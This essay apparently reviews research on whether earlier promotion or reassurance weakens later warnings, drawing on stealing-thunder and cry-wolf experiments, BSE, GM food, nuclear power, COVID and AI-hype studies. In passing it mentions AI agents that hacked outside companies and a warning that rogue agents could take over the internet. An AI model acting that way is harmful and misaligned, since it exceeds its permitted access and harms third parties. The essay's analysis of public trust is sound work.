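In most of these experiments, the bad news came from someone other than the source of the confident message. An AI company that gives the warning itself is doing something closer to "stealing thunder", in which a source reveals its own bad news before anyone else can. Trial lawyers do this to soften damaging evidence that the other side is about to present.

Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, pooled all six of their experiments, including some that had not worked well individually. The 1,573 participants, nearly all of them Canadian students, read about "Brian", either a politician whose team had taken money from a prohibited donor or a doctor whose patient had come to harm. Some learned this from a third party and others from Brian himself. Participants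 found him more trustworthy (a correlation of 0.13, or a *d* of about 0.26) and more credible (0.09, or about 0.18) when he disclosed it himself.

He gained more trust if he also explained why he was confessing or how he had discovered the problem. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues report a correlation of 0.13 for both the confession and the added explanation, but their test statistics (7.0 and 3.6, respectively) suggest that the explanation's effect was only about half as large. People trusted him slightly less when he gave both explanations than when he gave one.

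A company could apply this by explaining how it found a danger and why it decided to disclose it. OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had hacked outside companies is the kind of news these experiments study. But they only compare disclosing the news oneself with having someone else break it, and never with no news at all. The results suggest that OpenAI did better to admit the incident than to wait for Hugging Face to announce it, but they don't show that the admission left people more trusting than they had been in June.

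People who confess also seem more credible if they were unlikely to be found out, according to work by Krylova, Longacre and Phillips (2018) that Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite. Anthropic's announcement about Claude Mythos should therefore seem more credible, because outsiders had no access to the model and could hardly have discovered what it could do.

Other researchers have found situations in which coming forward doesn't help:

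- The audience notices an attempt at persuasion. Lee (2016), in *Weathering the crisis*, found that stealing thunder worked when people were not explicitly aware that the organisation was trying to persuade them. Many AI warnings come with a request for legislation, which makes the attempt obvious.
- The company already has a good name. In *Softening the blow* (2013), self-disclosure considerably reduced the damage for companies with a poor reputation but made no difference for well-regarded ones.
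- The trouble is a harmful product. According to Hegner, Beldad and Hulzink, in *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure and crisis type*, self-disclosure helped brands in a crisis over moral harm, but not in one over product harm. A warning that a company's own model is dangerous may fall into the unhelpful category.
- The audience lives somewhere else. Zhou and Shin, in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, compared six pairs of real crises in Western and non-Western countries and concluded that the tactic may not have the same power everywhere.

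Confessing may also do little to gain trust when money is at stake. In *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, players first decided whether to share money generously with a stranger. Other players then decided whether to trust them with money. Players who admitted that they had been mean received no more trust than players who said nothing. The experiments with Brian may overstate the effect of a confession, because students risked no money by rating a fictional politician as "sincere".

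### An honest word about one product

Disclosing a drawback can affect how people respond to something else from the same source. *From Product Disclosure to Brand Trust* describes experiments in which a food brand either volunteered a drawback of one product or praised itself. People then evaluated a second product from the brand. They trusted the second product more if the brand had disclosed the drawback than if it had praised itself or if they had seen nothing about the first product.

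This is one of the few designs in which people see self-promotion and then judge something new, as the claim about AI requires. In the terms of the vaccine debate, though, it shows a benefit of candour more clearly than a harm from promotion, because openness also produced better results than no earlier message. People were also judging another product for sale, which is very different from judging a warning.

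Admitting a drawback did less to raise people's reasoned confidence in the brand and their warmth towards it when the drawback was unexpected, and the gain that came through reasoned confidence was no longer reliable. This seems to conflict with the idea, from Eagly, Wood and Chaiken's polluted-river experiment, that a surprising statement is more convincing. The results probably differ because the lawyer in that experiment surprised people with his position, while the food brand surprised them with a fault in something they might eat. A company that has only ever praised AI and suddenly announces a catastrophic risk would surprise people with both its position and the danger, so these studies don't clearly predict how people would respond.

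### When the warnings are the false ones

The rival explanation is that people doubt new warnings because of earlier warnings, not earlier promotion. The experiments on this explanation have an advantage over all the evidence above because they measure how people respond to the next warning.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had people decide, night after night, whether to salt a town's roads or risk ice. Each time, they saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature and advice from a decision aid. The researchers varied how often the advice was a false alarm. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the experiment had 354 participants and produced what LeClerc and Joslyn believed was the first controlled evidence of a cry-wolf effect in decisions about the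 weather. They called the effect moderate. PR Newswire (2015), under the same title, adds that people trusted and followed warnings more if the warnings gave a probability.

Field studies of tornado warnings have found a similar effect. Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed between 12 and 29 percent more people, other things being equal, where the false-alarm ratio (the share of warnings that no tornado followed) was one standard deviation higher. Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. However, residents' impressions of how often false alarms happened did not match the actual rates. They may have responded to the false alarms without being able to say how common they were, or something else about those counties may explain why residents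 were less likely to protect themselves.

UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) concludes that warnings about hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time at prompting early action. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes this happening in Carnation, Washington. Each time the evacuation alarm went off, the mayor drove to the meeting point in the hills and waited for residents who never came. One resident said of the alarm, "I just don't trust it anymore."

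*Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that false alarms reduced drivers' compliance in some simulator studies, but in others drivers complied about equally often whatever the false-alarm rate. In one study, false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable system were less affected when it missed a real hazard.

### Which does more damage

A hidden or missed danger appears to damage trust in the source more than a single false alarm does, as it did with Eiser and White's nuclear managers. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* finds a similar asymmetry in volcanic history. The evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean in 1976 and 1977 later seemed justified, although no eruption followed. The failures to warn before deadly eruptions at Nevado del Ruiz, Ontake and Whakaari brought lasting criticism.

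There is currently better direct evidence that false alarms weaken later warnings than that earlier promotion does. Experiments and casualty figures both suggest that false alarms make people less likely to act on the next warning, but no experiment has tested whether a contradicted reassurance has the same effect. It would be reasonable to expect that it does, given how much it reduces trust.

The two studies can't be ranked by effect size. Batteux and colleagues measured trust after one contradiction by a government official. LeClerc and Joslyn measured decisions after a long run of advice from a decision aid, which had no motive to mislead and whose reliability participants could learn. People have no comparable record for AI warnings, because nobody has seen dozens of predicted AI catastrophes fail to happen, and many warnings have no date by which they could be proved wrong.

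The paper on eruption forecasts argues that compliance suffers most when people take an alert as a yes-or-no prediction, and suggests presenting it as a sign of raised risk. If people understood a warning of a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade that way, several quiet years would not contradict it. Amodei's September 2026 warning is easier to check. He feared that rogue agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, and if nothing like that happens by the end of September 2027, some people will remember a false alarm, even though he said only that it could happen.

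## Historical cases in which reassurance came before bad news

Experiments on trust last minutes or weeks, but governments and companies have sometimes reassured the public for years before bad news arrived. The best-known cases are British beef, genetically modified (GM) food, nuclear power and the COVID-19 pandemic. In all four, many people stopped believing reassurances. People who disbelieved a later warning because of the earlier reassurance are much harder to find. The clearest candidate is the public's response to a British ban on selling beef on the bone, but that response has other explanations.

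### British beef

Vets identified BSE, a fatal brain disease, in British cattle in 1986. By 1990 people were worried that they could catch it from beef. That May, the chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson, said that everyone could eat British beef safely, and the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered a beefburger to his four-year-old daughter in front of television cameras. Ministers went on reassuring the public until March 20, 1996, when the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that BSE had probably caused a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease in ten young people.

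Dorrell's announcement was a warning from the same government that had reassured the public. People believed it, and British beef consumption immediately fell by about 40 percent. The warning also did the government serious harm, since the European Union banned British beef exports within days. It therefore resembles Case B in the worked example, where a source with a record of promotion is convincing because it would be unlikely to give such a warning unless it had to.

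Shoppers had evidently listened to earlier warnings from outsiders too, despite years of reassurance from ministers who were still denying the danger. The Independent reported at the time of the announcement that beef sales had fallen by 20 percent after a BSE scare about five years before, then recovered within nine months. They had fallen by 17 percent after another scare just before Christmas 1995, when the neuropathologist Sir Bernard Tomlinson said publicly that he had stopped eating beefburgers.

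Shoppers also went back to beef fairly quickly. British households bought 15,893 tonnes in the four weeks to September 22, 1996, 19 percent less than in the last survey before the announcement, according to a minister's figures in Hansard (1996), the record of Parliament. By November total sales were at about 85 percent of their old level, although beefburger sales were still down 46 percent on the year, as Bentley reported in *Beefy sales let meat industry off the hook*. Part of the recovery came from a smaller number of customers each buying more beef.

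This does not show that trust recovered, because people can return to a product when it is cheap, or when they are tired of worrying, and still think that ministers misled them. Supermarkets had halved beef prices in March and April to clear their stocks, and other meats then became more expensive. The marketing manager of the Meat and Livestock Commission, an industry body, told Bentley that consumers were "totally bored with BSE". Faunalytics' *Influences On Behaviour Towards Food-Related Health Risks* describes a small pilot survey in which over a third of respondents had temporarily given up British beef, but the main lasting effect was on their attitudes to food regulation and official information. Some of the change in diet may have lasted too. Velásquez and Ferguson (2025) analysed European data from 1980 to 2020 and found that beef recovered against other meats after the crisis but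 lost ground to plant-based foods.

### What happened to trust after BSE

*How now, mad‐cow* (Smith, Young and Gibson, 1999) reports a survey of meat consumers in central Scotland that happened to be under way when Dorrell spoke. The researchers questioned 50 of the respondents again within three days and found that their trust in sources of information had fallen. Few historical studies have answers from the same people before and after the bad news, but this sample was tiny, and three days is too short to show whether the loss of trust lasted. The results also don't show how much of the fall came from anger at the earlier reassurance and how much from the shock of learning that beef could kill.

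Two years later Neil Coulson, a psychologist at the University of Plymouth, surveyed students about which sources they would trust. *BSE eroded faith in MPs* (Goddard, 1998) reports that people who were concerned about GM food were less likely to trust the government for information after its handling of BSE. The most important quality in a source was a record of being right. This fits the idea that confidence depends on past performance, but the respondents were all students, and their answers were retrospective.

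In October 2000, the official BSE inquiry under Lord Phillips concluded that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials had believed the risk to humans was remote and had been anxious to prevent an alarmist overreaction. The inquiry nevertheless judged that the "campaign of reassurance was a mistake". It said the public felt betrayed in March 1996 and lost confidence in what the government said about risk. The inquiry had excellent evidence of what officials knew and said, from their own papers and testimony, but weaker evidence of what the public felt. Still, its verdict is uncomfortable for anyone who promotes AI in good faith, because it implies that the government's sincerity did little to protect public trust.

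The damage does not show up in general measures of trust. Ipsos' *Veracity Index 2025* (2025) gives figures going back to 1983 for how many British adults trust various professions to tell the truth. Trust in politicians was 18 percent in 1983 and peaked at 23 percent in 1999, three years after Dorrell's announcement. Trust in government ministers peaked at 25 percent in 2008. The change of government in 1997 may have hidden some of the loss, but BSE didn't cause a lasting collapse of trust in politicians in general.

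People were more suspicious about food. A MORI poll for the Cabinet Office found that most of the public did not trust the government to tell the truth about matters such as beef on the bone or GM food, and trusted scientists more than ministers. Yet 86 percent said they had confidence in the food they ate, according to Farmers Weekly's *Government not trusted on food safety* (1999). So people could distrust what the government said about food and still feel confident eating it.

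### The ban on beef on the bone

In December 1997 the new Labour government banned the sale of T-bone steaks, ribs and other beef on the bone because its scientific advisers thought these cuts might transmit BSE. Many people reacted by buying more of them. *Meat traders march in battle to save beef-on-the-bone* (Sengupta, 1997) reports that, according to butchers, sales had risen in the last weeks before the ban, in some cases by up to 300 percent. Some butchers planned to keep selling the cuts, while others took bulk orders in advance and offered to "store" the meat for customers. According to Hansard's *Beef ban*, an MP complained early the next year that the banned cuts were still widely available, and another cited a poll on Teletext, a television information service, in which 94 percent had no confidence in the government's measures or did not support them. Such polls usually count whoever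 chooses to respond, so the result probably reflects the views of angry viewers more than those of the whole country.

People may have believed the government's warning about beef on the bone even though they ignored it. Their response appears to fit the claim about AI, because the warning followed years of government assurances that beef was safe. But Tasker (1999) recalls in *The long wait for beef on the bone* that the agriculture minister, Jack Cunningham, acknowledged that the risk was small. One MP who opposed the ban put the chance of catching CJD from such cuts at 1 in 1.2 million. Someone who accepted all the official advice could still decide that a rib of beef was worth the risk and resent the government for taking away the choice.

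The ministry also mixed its warning with more reassurance. In the MAFF news release *Bone-in Beef Ban Takes Effect Tonight* (1997), Cunningham said he was acting so that people could eat British beef "with complete confidence". A junior minister later told Parliament that the ban concerned sales, and that people who already had T-bones in their freezers should "be treated as adults". People could reasonably have concluded that the danger wasn't pressing.

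Nobody seems to have asked the people buying T-bones whether they disbelieved the advice or accepted the risk. Sales figures can't show which it was, and usage figures couldn't either if people kept using an AI assistant after its maker had warned about it.

### Monsanto's advertisements

The American company Monsanto tried to sell its first GM products in Europe in 1996, the year of Dorrell's announcement. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Monsanto’s public relations stumbles partly responsible for GMOs bad reputation* (2017) reports that British consumers rebelled even though European regulators had approved the product. Supermarkets boycotted GM food, and tabloids called it "frankenfoods".

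In June 1998 Monsanto began a £1 million advertising campaign in the British press. The company wanted to make GM food more acceptable to wealthier and better-educated people, according to edie's *Leaked memo shows “collapse of public support” for GM crops*. Reuters Events describes full-page advertisements that called food biotechnology "a matter of opinions" in the headline and told readers how to contact the company's critics. Monbiot (1998), in *Counter Spun*, thought this even-handedness was a trick, because Monsanto said in the same advertisements that it wanted to encourage a "positive understanding" of the technology. TechNet similarly promised a "balanced, fact-based conversation" about AI.

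In 1999, Britain's Advertising Standards Authority, which the advertising industry funds to police itself, considered complaints about Monsanto's campaign. It rejected many of them but upheld several, partly because the company had presented its opinions as accepted facts.

By then Monsanto knew from its own polling that it was losing public support. Greenberg Research had been surveying the British public for the company, and someone leaked the results to Greenpeace. BioWorld reported that the share of people who found GM food unacceptable rose from 38 percent in October 1997 to 51 percent eleven months later, and the share who were extremely negative rose from 20 percent to a third. (Farmers Weekly's *Public are against GM food, admits Monsanto study* (1998) gives 35 percent instead of 38.) The pollsters described an "on-going collapse of public support".

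The campaign failed, but these figures don't show that it backfired. It started about eight months into an eleven-month decline, and the pollsters thought the decline had been steady, with perhaps some acceleration at the end. In August 1998 the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his laboratory, though the Royal Society later judged his study flawed. His claim alone could account for any acceleration. The rulings against the advertisements came the following year, so they can't explain it.

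The memos are more revealing about regulators, reporting that confidence in *all* regulatory agencies had slipped. In earlier focus groups, people had become less supportive of Monsanto's products when they learned that British food safety agencies had approved the seed. BSE is the obvious reason this official reassurance reduced support, since official assurances about beef had recently failed. Greenpeace had an interest in publicising the most embarrassing passages, but pollsters have little reason to tell a paying client that its position is worse than it is.

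The pollsters found that supermarkets had very high credibility, even though they had sold the beef. Supermarkets were also free to stop selling GM food, and several soon did.

GM food also differs from the other cases because no equivalent of CJD ever emerged. People believed the warnings rather than the reassurances, although the GM foods on sale were safe to eat, as far as anyone has shown. This suggests that heavy promotion of AI by a distrusted company might make people too ready to believe warnings, a possibility that critics of promotion seldom discuss.

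Not everyone was convinced that GM food was dangerous, though. After "GM Nation?", a government-sponsored public debate in 2003, MORI found that 36 percent of people opposed GM food, 13 percent supported it and 39 percent neither supported nor opposed it. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 85 percent thought too little was known about its long-term health effects, but 56 percent agreed that GM crops could benefit people in developing countries.

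### Nuclear power

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that Americans' children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". The commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress separated the two roles in 1974. Americans could see from their electricity bills that his prediction was wrong well before any American reactor had a famous accident.

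On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, played down the accident at first, but by that afternoon the state's lieutenant governor was telling reporters that the situation was worse than the company had led officials to believe. Two days later, Governor Dick Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave. His advice applied to about 3,500 people, but roughly 144,000 left.

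After two days of reassurance and confusion, far more people acted on the governor's advice than it was meant for, which is the opposite of disbelieving a warning. Many of them probably thought he was still understating the danger. If a company or government is known for playing things down, people may take a mild warning from it as a sign of something much worse.

The effect on American opinion is hard to isolate. Support for building more nuclear plants had been falling for several years before the accident. It dropped afterwards and partly recovered within months, then declined again in the early 1980s, when construction costs were rising sharply.

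For decades, government and industry in Japan told the public that a severe nuclear accident could not happen there, a claim known in Japan as the "safety myth". The myth also constrained utilities and officials, who were reluctant to add safeguards or hold realistic evacuation drills because doing so would have implied that the plants were dangerous. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. A commission appointed by the Japanese parliament concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and that the regulators had been too close to the industry.

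Polls by the newspaper Asahi Shimbun suggest that the accident alone did not turn the public against nuclear power. In April 2011, with the reactors still out of control, 41 percent of respondents wanted Japan to reduce or abandon nuclear power, compared with 28 percent in 2007. By June, 74 percent favoured phasing it out gradually. The questions differed, and "gradually" makes a phase-out easier to accept, so the true change was probably smaller. But during those two months, the public also kept learning what the operator and the government had known and not disclosed, and heard confirmation that the fuel had melted. This is some evidence that the concealment did more damage on top of the accident's.

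The industry made its position worse in July 2011, when news broke that Kyushu Electric had asked employees to pose as ordinary citizens and send messages of support to a televised discussion about restarting its reactors. This tactic was cruder than Build American AI's recruitment of "grassroots advocates", who are at least real supporters.

Many people disbelieved official reassurances about radiation in the months after the Fukushima accident. They bitterly mocked the government's repeated statement that there was no "immediate" effect on health, because they were worried about getting cancer years later. But opposition to nuclear power eventually weakened, and in February 2023, after a steep rise in energy prices, a majority in an Asahi poll favoured restarting reactors for the first time since the accident.

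### Masks and vaccines

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, officials in several countries told the public not to wear masks. The US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, urged people in February 2020 to stop buying them and said they did not protect the general public. On April 3 the CDC recommended cloth face coverings for everyone. Officials later explained they had worried about shortages for health workers.

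Despite the reversal, most Americans followed the new advice. In CDC surveys, 62 percent of adults who had left home in the past week said within days of the recommendation that they had covered their faces, and 76 percent said so by mid-May. Some were obeying shop rules or local orders, and people tend to exaggerate their good behaviour in surveys. Critics of masks brought up the reversal for years afterwards, and it may have reduced the trust that officials needed later.

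The best-documented example of officials being less than candid about vaccines concerns herd immunity, the point at which enough people are immune to stop a disease from spreading. Anthony Fauci, the US president's chief medical adviser, first said that this would take 60 to 70 percent of the population and then raised the figure in steps to 85 percent. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports his explanation that the earlier figures had not exactly matched what he believed, because he had adjusted them to what he felt the public would accept.

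In the same paper's survey of 763 vaccine-hesitant Germans, 35 percent said official communication had made them more sceptical, 53.5 percent said it had not changed their view of vaccines, and 12 percent had become more open to them. Among the more sceptical people who had found the communication incomprehensible, 37 percent said their main reason was that politicians' and scientists' claims had not matched the reality of the pandemic. Another 35 percent said it was that they had heard the vaccine was 90 percent effective and then seen vaccinated people catch the virus.

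Nearly three-quarters of this group put a contradicted message first, much like the one in Batteux and colleagues' experiment. But people whose opinion of vaccines hadn't changed chose the same two reasons almost as often (32 and 31 percent), so noticing that officials had been wrong was evidently not enough to make someone more sceptical. Participants also picked from a list the researchers had written.

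A bigger problem is that the survey included only people who were still hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines when the project recruited them in 2022. It left out anyone the official messages had already persuaded, so it can't show whether those messages drove away more people than they won over.

The 90 percent figure was also about right when officials first used it. It came from trials against the original virus, and the Omicron variant later evaded much of the protection. AI companies face the same difficulty when they describe a model as safe. Even if they are right, the public may apply the assurance to later, more capable models and feel deceived when one causes harm.

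### From ministers to scientists

The claim about AI matters most if distrust of promoters spreads to regulators and independent scientists, whose warnings the public may need. Some distrust did spread this way after BSE. Lord Jenkin, who chaired a parliamentary inquiry into science and society, told a meeting in 2000 that surveys showed public mistrust of, and even hostility to, scientists and scientific regulators. According to a summary by the Foundation for Science and Technology (2000), he cited as background BSE, the GM debate and Brent Spar, an oil installation that Shell had planned to sink in the Atlantic.

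Polls suggest that the mistrust was more selective. The Independent reported that in a private MORI poll for ministers, only 35 percent of people trusted the government to make decisions about biotechnology for them. They trusted doctors most, and doctors had just called for a moratorium on commercial GM planting, despite the government's reassurances.

A later MORI poll of more than 1,500 people is more relevant because it covered a danger that the government itself was warning about. BBC's *Public 'distrusts official advice'* reports that only about a third of people trusted the government to tell the truth about climate change. About twice as many trusted independent scientists or environmental groups, but trust in scientists fell when people learned that the scientists worked for the government. If the same is true of AI, a researcher who leaves a company may be more credible than one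 who gives the same warning from inside it. The poll can't show whether the government's earlier statements, about BSE or anything else, caused the distrust.

Researchers disagree about what COVID-19 did to trust in science. De Maria, Branda and colleagues (2026), in *From Vaccine Skepticism to Institutional Distrust*, argue that the pandemic turned doubts about particular vaccines into a broader distrust of institutions, which now affects routine immunisation too. They chose studies purposively, without a fixed protocol, so their review explains the argument better than it tests it. A British survey of 5,281 adults in 2025 offers some support. Seventy percent agreed that scientists want to make life better for the average person, down from 82 percent six years earlier and the lowest share since 2005, according to Times Higher Education's *Public losing trust in scientists, finds major UK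 poll*.

In the United States, 58.5 percent of people say the pandemic raised their trust in scientists and 18.8 percent say it lowered it, according to Research!America (2025), a group that campaigns for medical research. *The surprising truth about trust in science* (Nature, 2026) cites a 28-country survey in which 76 percent of people trusted scientists and 49 percent trusted government leaders, but it also describes trust in science as increasingly political. Average trust can stay high while part of the public stops listening, and a warning about AI might need to reach those people.

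### Why these cases are remembered

People remember these four cases because trust broke down, and that alone makes reassurance look more dangerous than it may be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 countries each suffer a serious safety scare, and that officials had loudly promised safety in 20 of them. Trust collapses in 12 of the 20 countries with promises and in 10 of the 20 without. The promises then raised the risk of collapse from 50 to 60 percent. But a historian who collects only famous cases of broken promises will find the 12 collapses and miss the 8 countries where trust survived.

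One exception came in December 2003, when the United States discovered its first case of BSE. The agriculture secretary, Ann Veneman, said she still planned to serve beef for Christmas dinner, the same kind of reassurance as Gummer's burger. The following year, Gallup found that 31 percent of Americans had "a great deal" of confidence in the federal government to keep food safe, up from 19 percent in 2002. No wave of human cases followed, so the episode is largely forgotten.

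Harm and fear can also lower trust without any earlier reassurance. When Dorrell made his announcement, beef consumption also collapsed in Germany and Italy, although neither country had reported any BSE cases at the time and Gummer's burger had not been aimed at their consumers. This suggests that much of the fall in Britain was due to fear of the disease. The comparison is imperfect because German and Italian officials had made their own statements about beef.

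Japan found its first case of BSE in September 2001. In a Kyodo News poll the next month, 56.7 percent of people did not believe the government's declaration that Japanese beef was safe, and 41.1 percent did, according to *Public skeptical about safety of Japanese beef* (The Japan Times, 2001). The government made that declaration after the case was found, when people already had a reason to doubt it. Nearly four in five also thought that the health authorities had handled the matter badly, so the distrust may have come as much from incompetence as from anything officials had said beforehand.

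Other events also make it hard to isolate the effect of reassurance. Within weeks of Dorrell's announcement, Wynne pointed out in *Patronising Joe Public* (1996) that BSE had become linked to Britain's quarrels with Europe, industrial farming, deregulation and ministries' closeness to the industries they oversaw. Wynne thought that public identification with official bodies was already eroding fast. In February 1999 the British press turned against GM food, and a study for the UK Parliament lists the stories that drove the coverage: Pusztai's potato research, the business interests of the science minister Lord Sainsbury, leaked reports, and Monsanto.

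### A promoted treatment whose warning people believed

Hormone replacement therapy is a good test of whether promotion generally makes people ignore warnings. Drug companies began promoting it to women in the 1960s, first as a way to stay young and later as protection against heart disease and other ailments of age, and many doctors agreed. American prescriptions rose from 58 million in 1995 to 90 million in 1999, according to Hersh, Stefanick and Stafford (2004).

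In July 2002 researchers stopped part of the Women's Health Initiative, a large US government-funded trial, because women taking a common combination of hormones had more breast cancer, heart attacks and strokes than women taking a placebo. Patients and doctors responded almost immediately, and in the first half of 2003 prescriptions for Prempro, the brand in the trial, were 66 percent lower than a year before. Decades of promotion had not stopped people from heeding the warning, and some women may have acted on it faster because they felt the drug companies had misled them.

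The warning had advantages that AI warnings lack. It came from a randomised trial that had thousands of participants and was not run to sell a product. It gave a number for each risk, and a woman who believed it could protect herself by stopping a pill. Warnings that AI might cause a catastrophe have no comparable trial behind them, and they often come from companies that make the technology. Someone who believes them has no similarly simple way to protect herself.

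## Experiments on AI hype, AI warnings and who delivers them

No published experiment appears to have tested whether seeing promotion of AI makes people less likely to believe a later warning about it. Nearly all experiments on AI messages show each participant either a positive message or a negative one. They can measure whether promotion makes people like AI and whether warnings frighten them, but they provide little evidence on whether promotion makes the promoter less credible.

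### The nearest design

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,936 American adults in March 2020, well before ChatGPT. All of them read a definition of AI. One group read nothing more. A second also read a sentence saying that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, a third read one saying that it could disrupt lives and even end humanity, and a fourth read both sentences in random order. Everyone then rated their support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4.

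Average support was 2.50 with no extra sentence, 2.59 after the promise, 2.41 after the danger and 2.55 after both. Only the gap between the promise and the danger was statistically significant, and it was small (*d* = 0.17). Support also varied with the combination of text and pictures, from a high of 2.70 when the promise came with images of Alexa and Siri to a low of 2.22 when the danger came with images of film villains such as the Terminator.

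About half of the 473 people who read both sentences must have read the promise first, and so saw promotion followed by a warning, but the paper reports them together with the people who read the danger first. Separating the two groups would reveal little about whether the promise reduced trust in the warning, because the outcome was support for AI. Someone who read the promise and then the danger might support AI more than someone who read only the danger, either because the promise made the danger less believable or because the promise was itself persuasive. Both sentences also began with "Some say", so readers had no particular speaker to stop trusting.

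The research lacks a version of Batteux and colleagues' vaccine experiment in which an AI company either promotes AI or says something neutral, and then warns about AI's risks.

### Hype without much distrust

*The hype effect*, a 2025 preprint, describes an experiment in which 622 Americans each watched one of ten video segments about self-driving cars or AI in finance. The segments varied in how much they exaggerated, whether the outcome was good or bad, and whether they came from a neutral source, an international broadcaster or a scientific institution. Neither the amount of hype nor the kind of outcome had much direct effect on how credible viewers found scientists.

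This counts against the simplest version of the claim, that people who hear exaggeration immediately think less of the experts associated with it. It counts equally against blaming alarmism, since some of the videos exaggerated bad outcomes.

However, a single short video is a weak test of a long campaign. Viewers could not find out that the video had exaggerated, and in the vaccine experiment the confident official lost no more trust than the cautious one until the facts contradicted them both. Repetition could also matter, because people who tolerate one excited report about self-driving cars may lose patience after fifty. The video was also news coverage, so viewers could have blamed any exaggeration on the journalist, which they could not do with a company's own advertisement.

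The sample was also small for so many videos. With about 62 people per video, a comparison of any two had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about half a standard deviation. Combining the videos into two equal groups would lower that threshold to about 0.22 standard deviations, which is still larger than the loss of trust in the nuclear power experiment.

Viewers who felt more anxious rated scientists, journalists and news sources as less credible. If anxiety causes distrust, a frightening warning about AI would somewhat reduce trust in whoever delivers it, whether or not a campaign had promoted AI first. But the researchers measured anxiety after the video and did not assign it at random, so people who already distrusted the news may have found the video more upsetting.

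### What good news about AI does

Positive messages can change opinions quickly. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Two groups read that AI saves energy and helps to monitor the environment, one from a scientist and the other from a journalist. Two more read about AI's electricity use and carbon emissions, again one from each messenger. The fifth group read nothing. The table shows the change in points relative to the group that read nothing, with both messengers combined.

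| Measure | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI helps the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Belief that AI is good for humanity | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Intention to use AI | −0.6 (not significant) | −9.3 |

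Reading a few paragraphs left the two groups 50 points apart on the environmental question, which was scored from −100 to 100. Some of the smaller effects are less certain. For example, the drop in support for subsidies was significant only after adjusting for people's other characteristics. According to the paper's abstract, good news also lowered support for regulation, but the combined effect was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.069).

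Good news about AI mostly changed opinion on its own subject, while bad news about AI's electricity use and emissions also made people more pessimistic about its effect on humanity. This suggests that advertisements about AI in hospitals might do little to reassure people about extinction. But the negative text described AI in general, while the positive one described particular uses, such as making buildings more efficient. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the difference.

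Good news about one product did increase interest in another, in one direction. People who had read about energy-saving buildings were also more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription (up 8 points), although the two products have little in common. Brodeur and colleagues infer that consumers group very different technologies together as "AI". They may group the companies together too, as spillover requires, but the researchers didn't ask about companies.

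Promotion can also increase trust in AI itself, but not reliably. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) had 862 German adults read an article about a study in which a chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. One version emphasised progress and the other risk. Readers of the progress version trusted the AI 0.43 points more on a seven-point scale.

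That figure applies only when the article described the chatbot in neutral terms. When the article described it as precise and objective, or as warm and empathetic, the progress version's advantage practically disappeared (−0.05 and 0.03 points, based on the regression results). If a few adjectives can cancel the effect, it is probably weak evidence of how people respond to AI promotion in general.

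The second experiment partly follows the sequence in the claim. Another 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages, again in a progress or a risk version, and a few minutes later used a chatbot to learn about a different subject, brain–computer interfaces. The article made almost no difference to how much they trusted the chatbot. It had no reliable direct effect, but the risk version indirectly lowered trust by about 0.05 points, because it made people more afraid and more fearful people trusted the chatbot slightly less.

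Many participants in both experiments may not have been paying attention. Silva Luna and colleagues had planned to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions, but relaxed the rule because it would have removed about three-quarters of the sample.

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* reports that, in two preregistered experiments (2026), telling people that scientists agreed increased their support for AI. Promoters therefore have a reason to seek scientists' endorsements, and people may judge those scientists' later warnings in light of what they endorsed.

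Promotion could therefore weaken a warning by making people more confident in AI, even if they think no worse of the promoter.

People also trust scientific advances less when they involve AI. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, had 1,491 Americans read about recent advances in linguistics, medicine and dating. One group read only about advances that involved AI, and the other only about advances that didn't. The gap in trust was smallest in medicine and largest in dating. Fear was the largest factor in the linguistics gap, and a difference in excitement was the largest in medicine. However, the AI text on dating was about romance with chatbots, which many people would find off-putting even if they trusted the technology. And because everyone read about some advance, the results show only that people trust AI advances less than other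 scientific advances, not that news about AI lowers trust.

### Whether warnings get through

Some critics of the AI industry worry that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing, such as bias and misinformation, and that this suits the companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for this distraction in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, mostly American and some British. Participants read five headlines with short introductions that were either all about existential risks, all about present harms or all about benefits. A control group read none.

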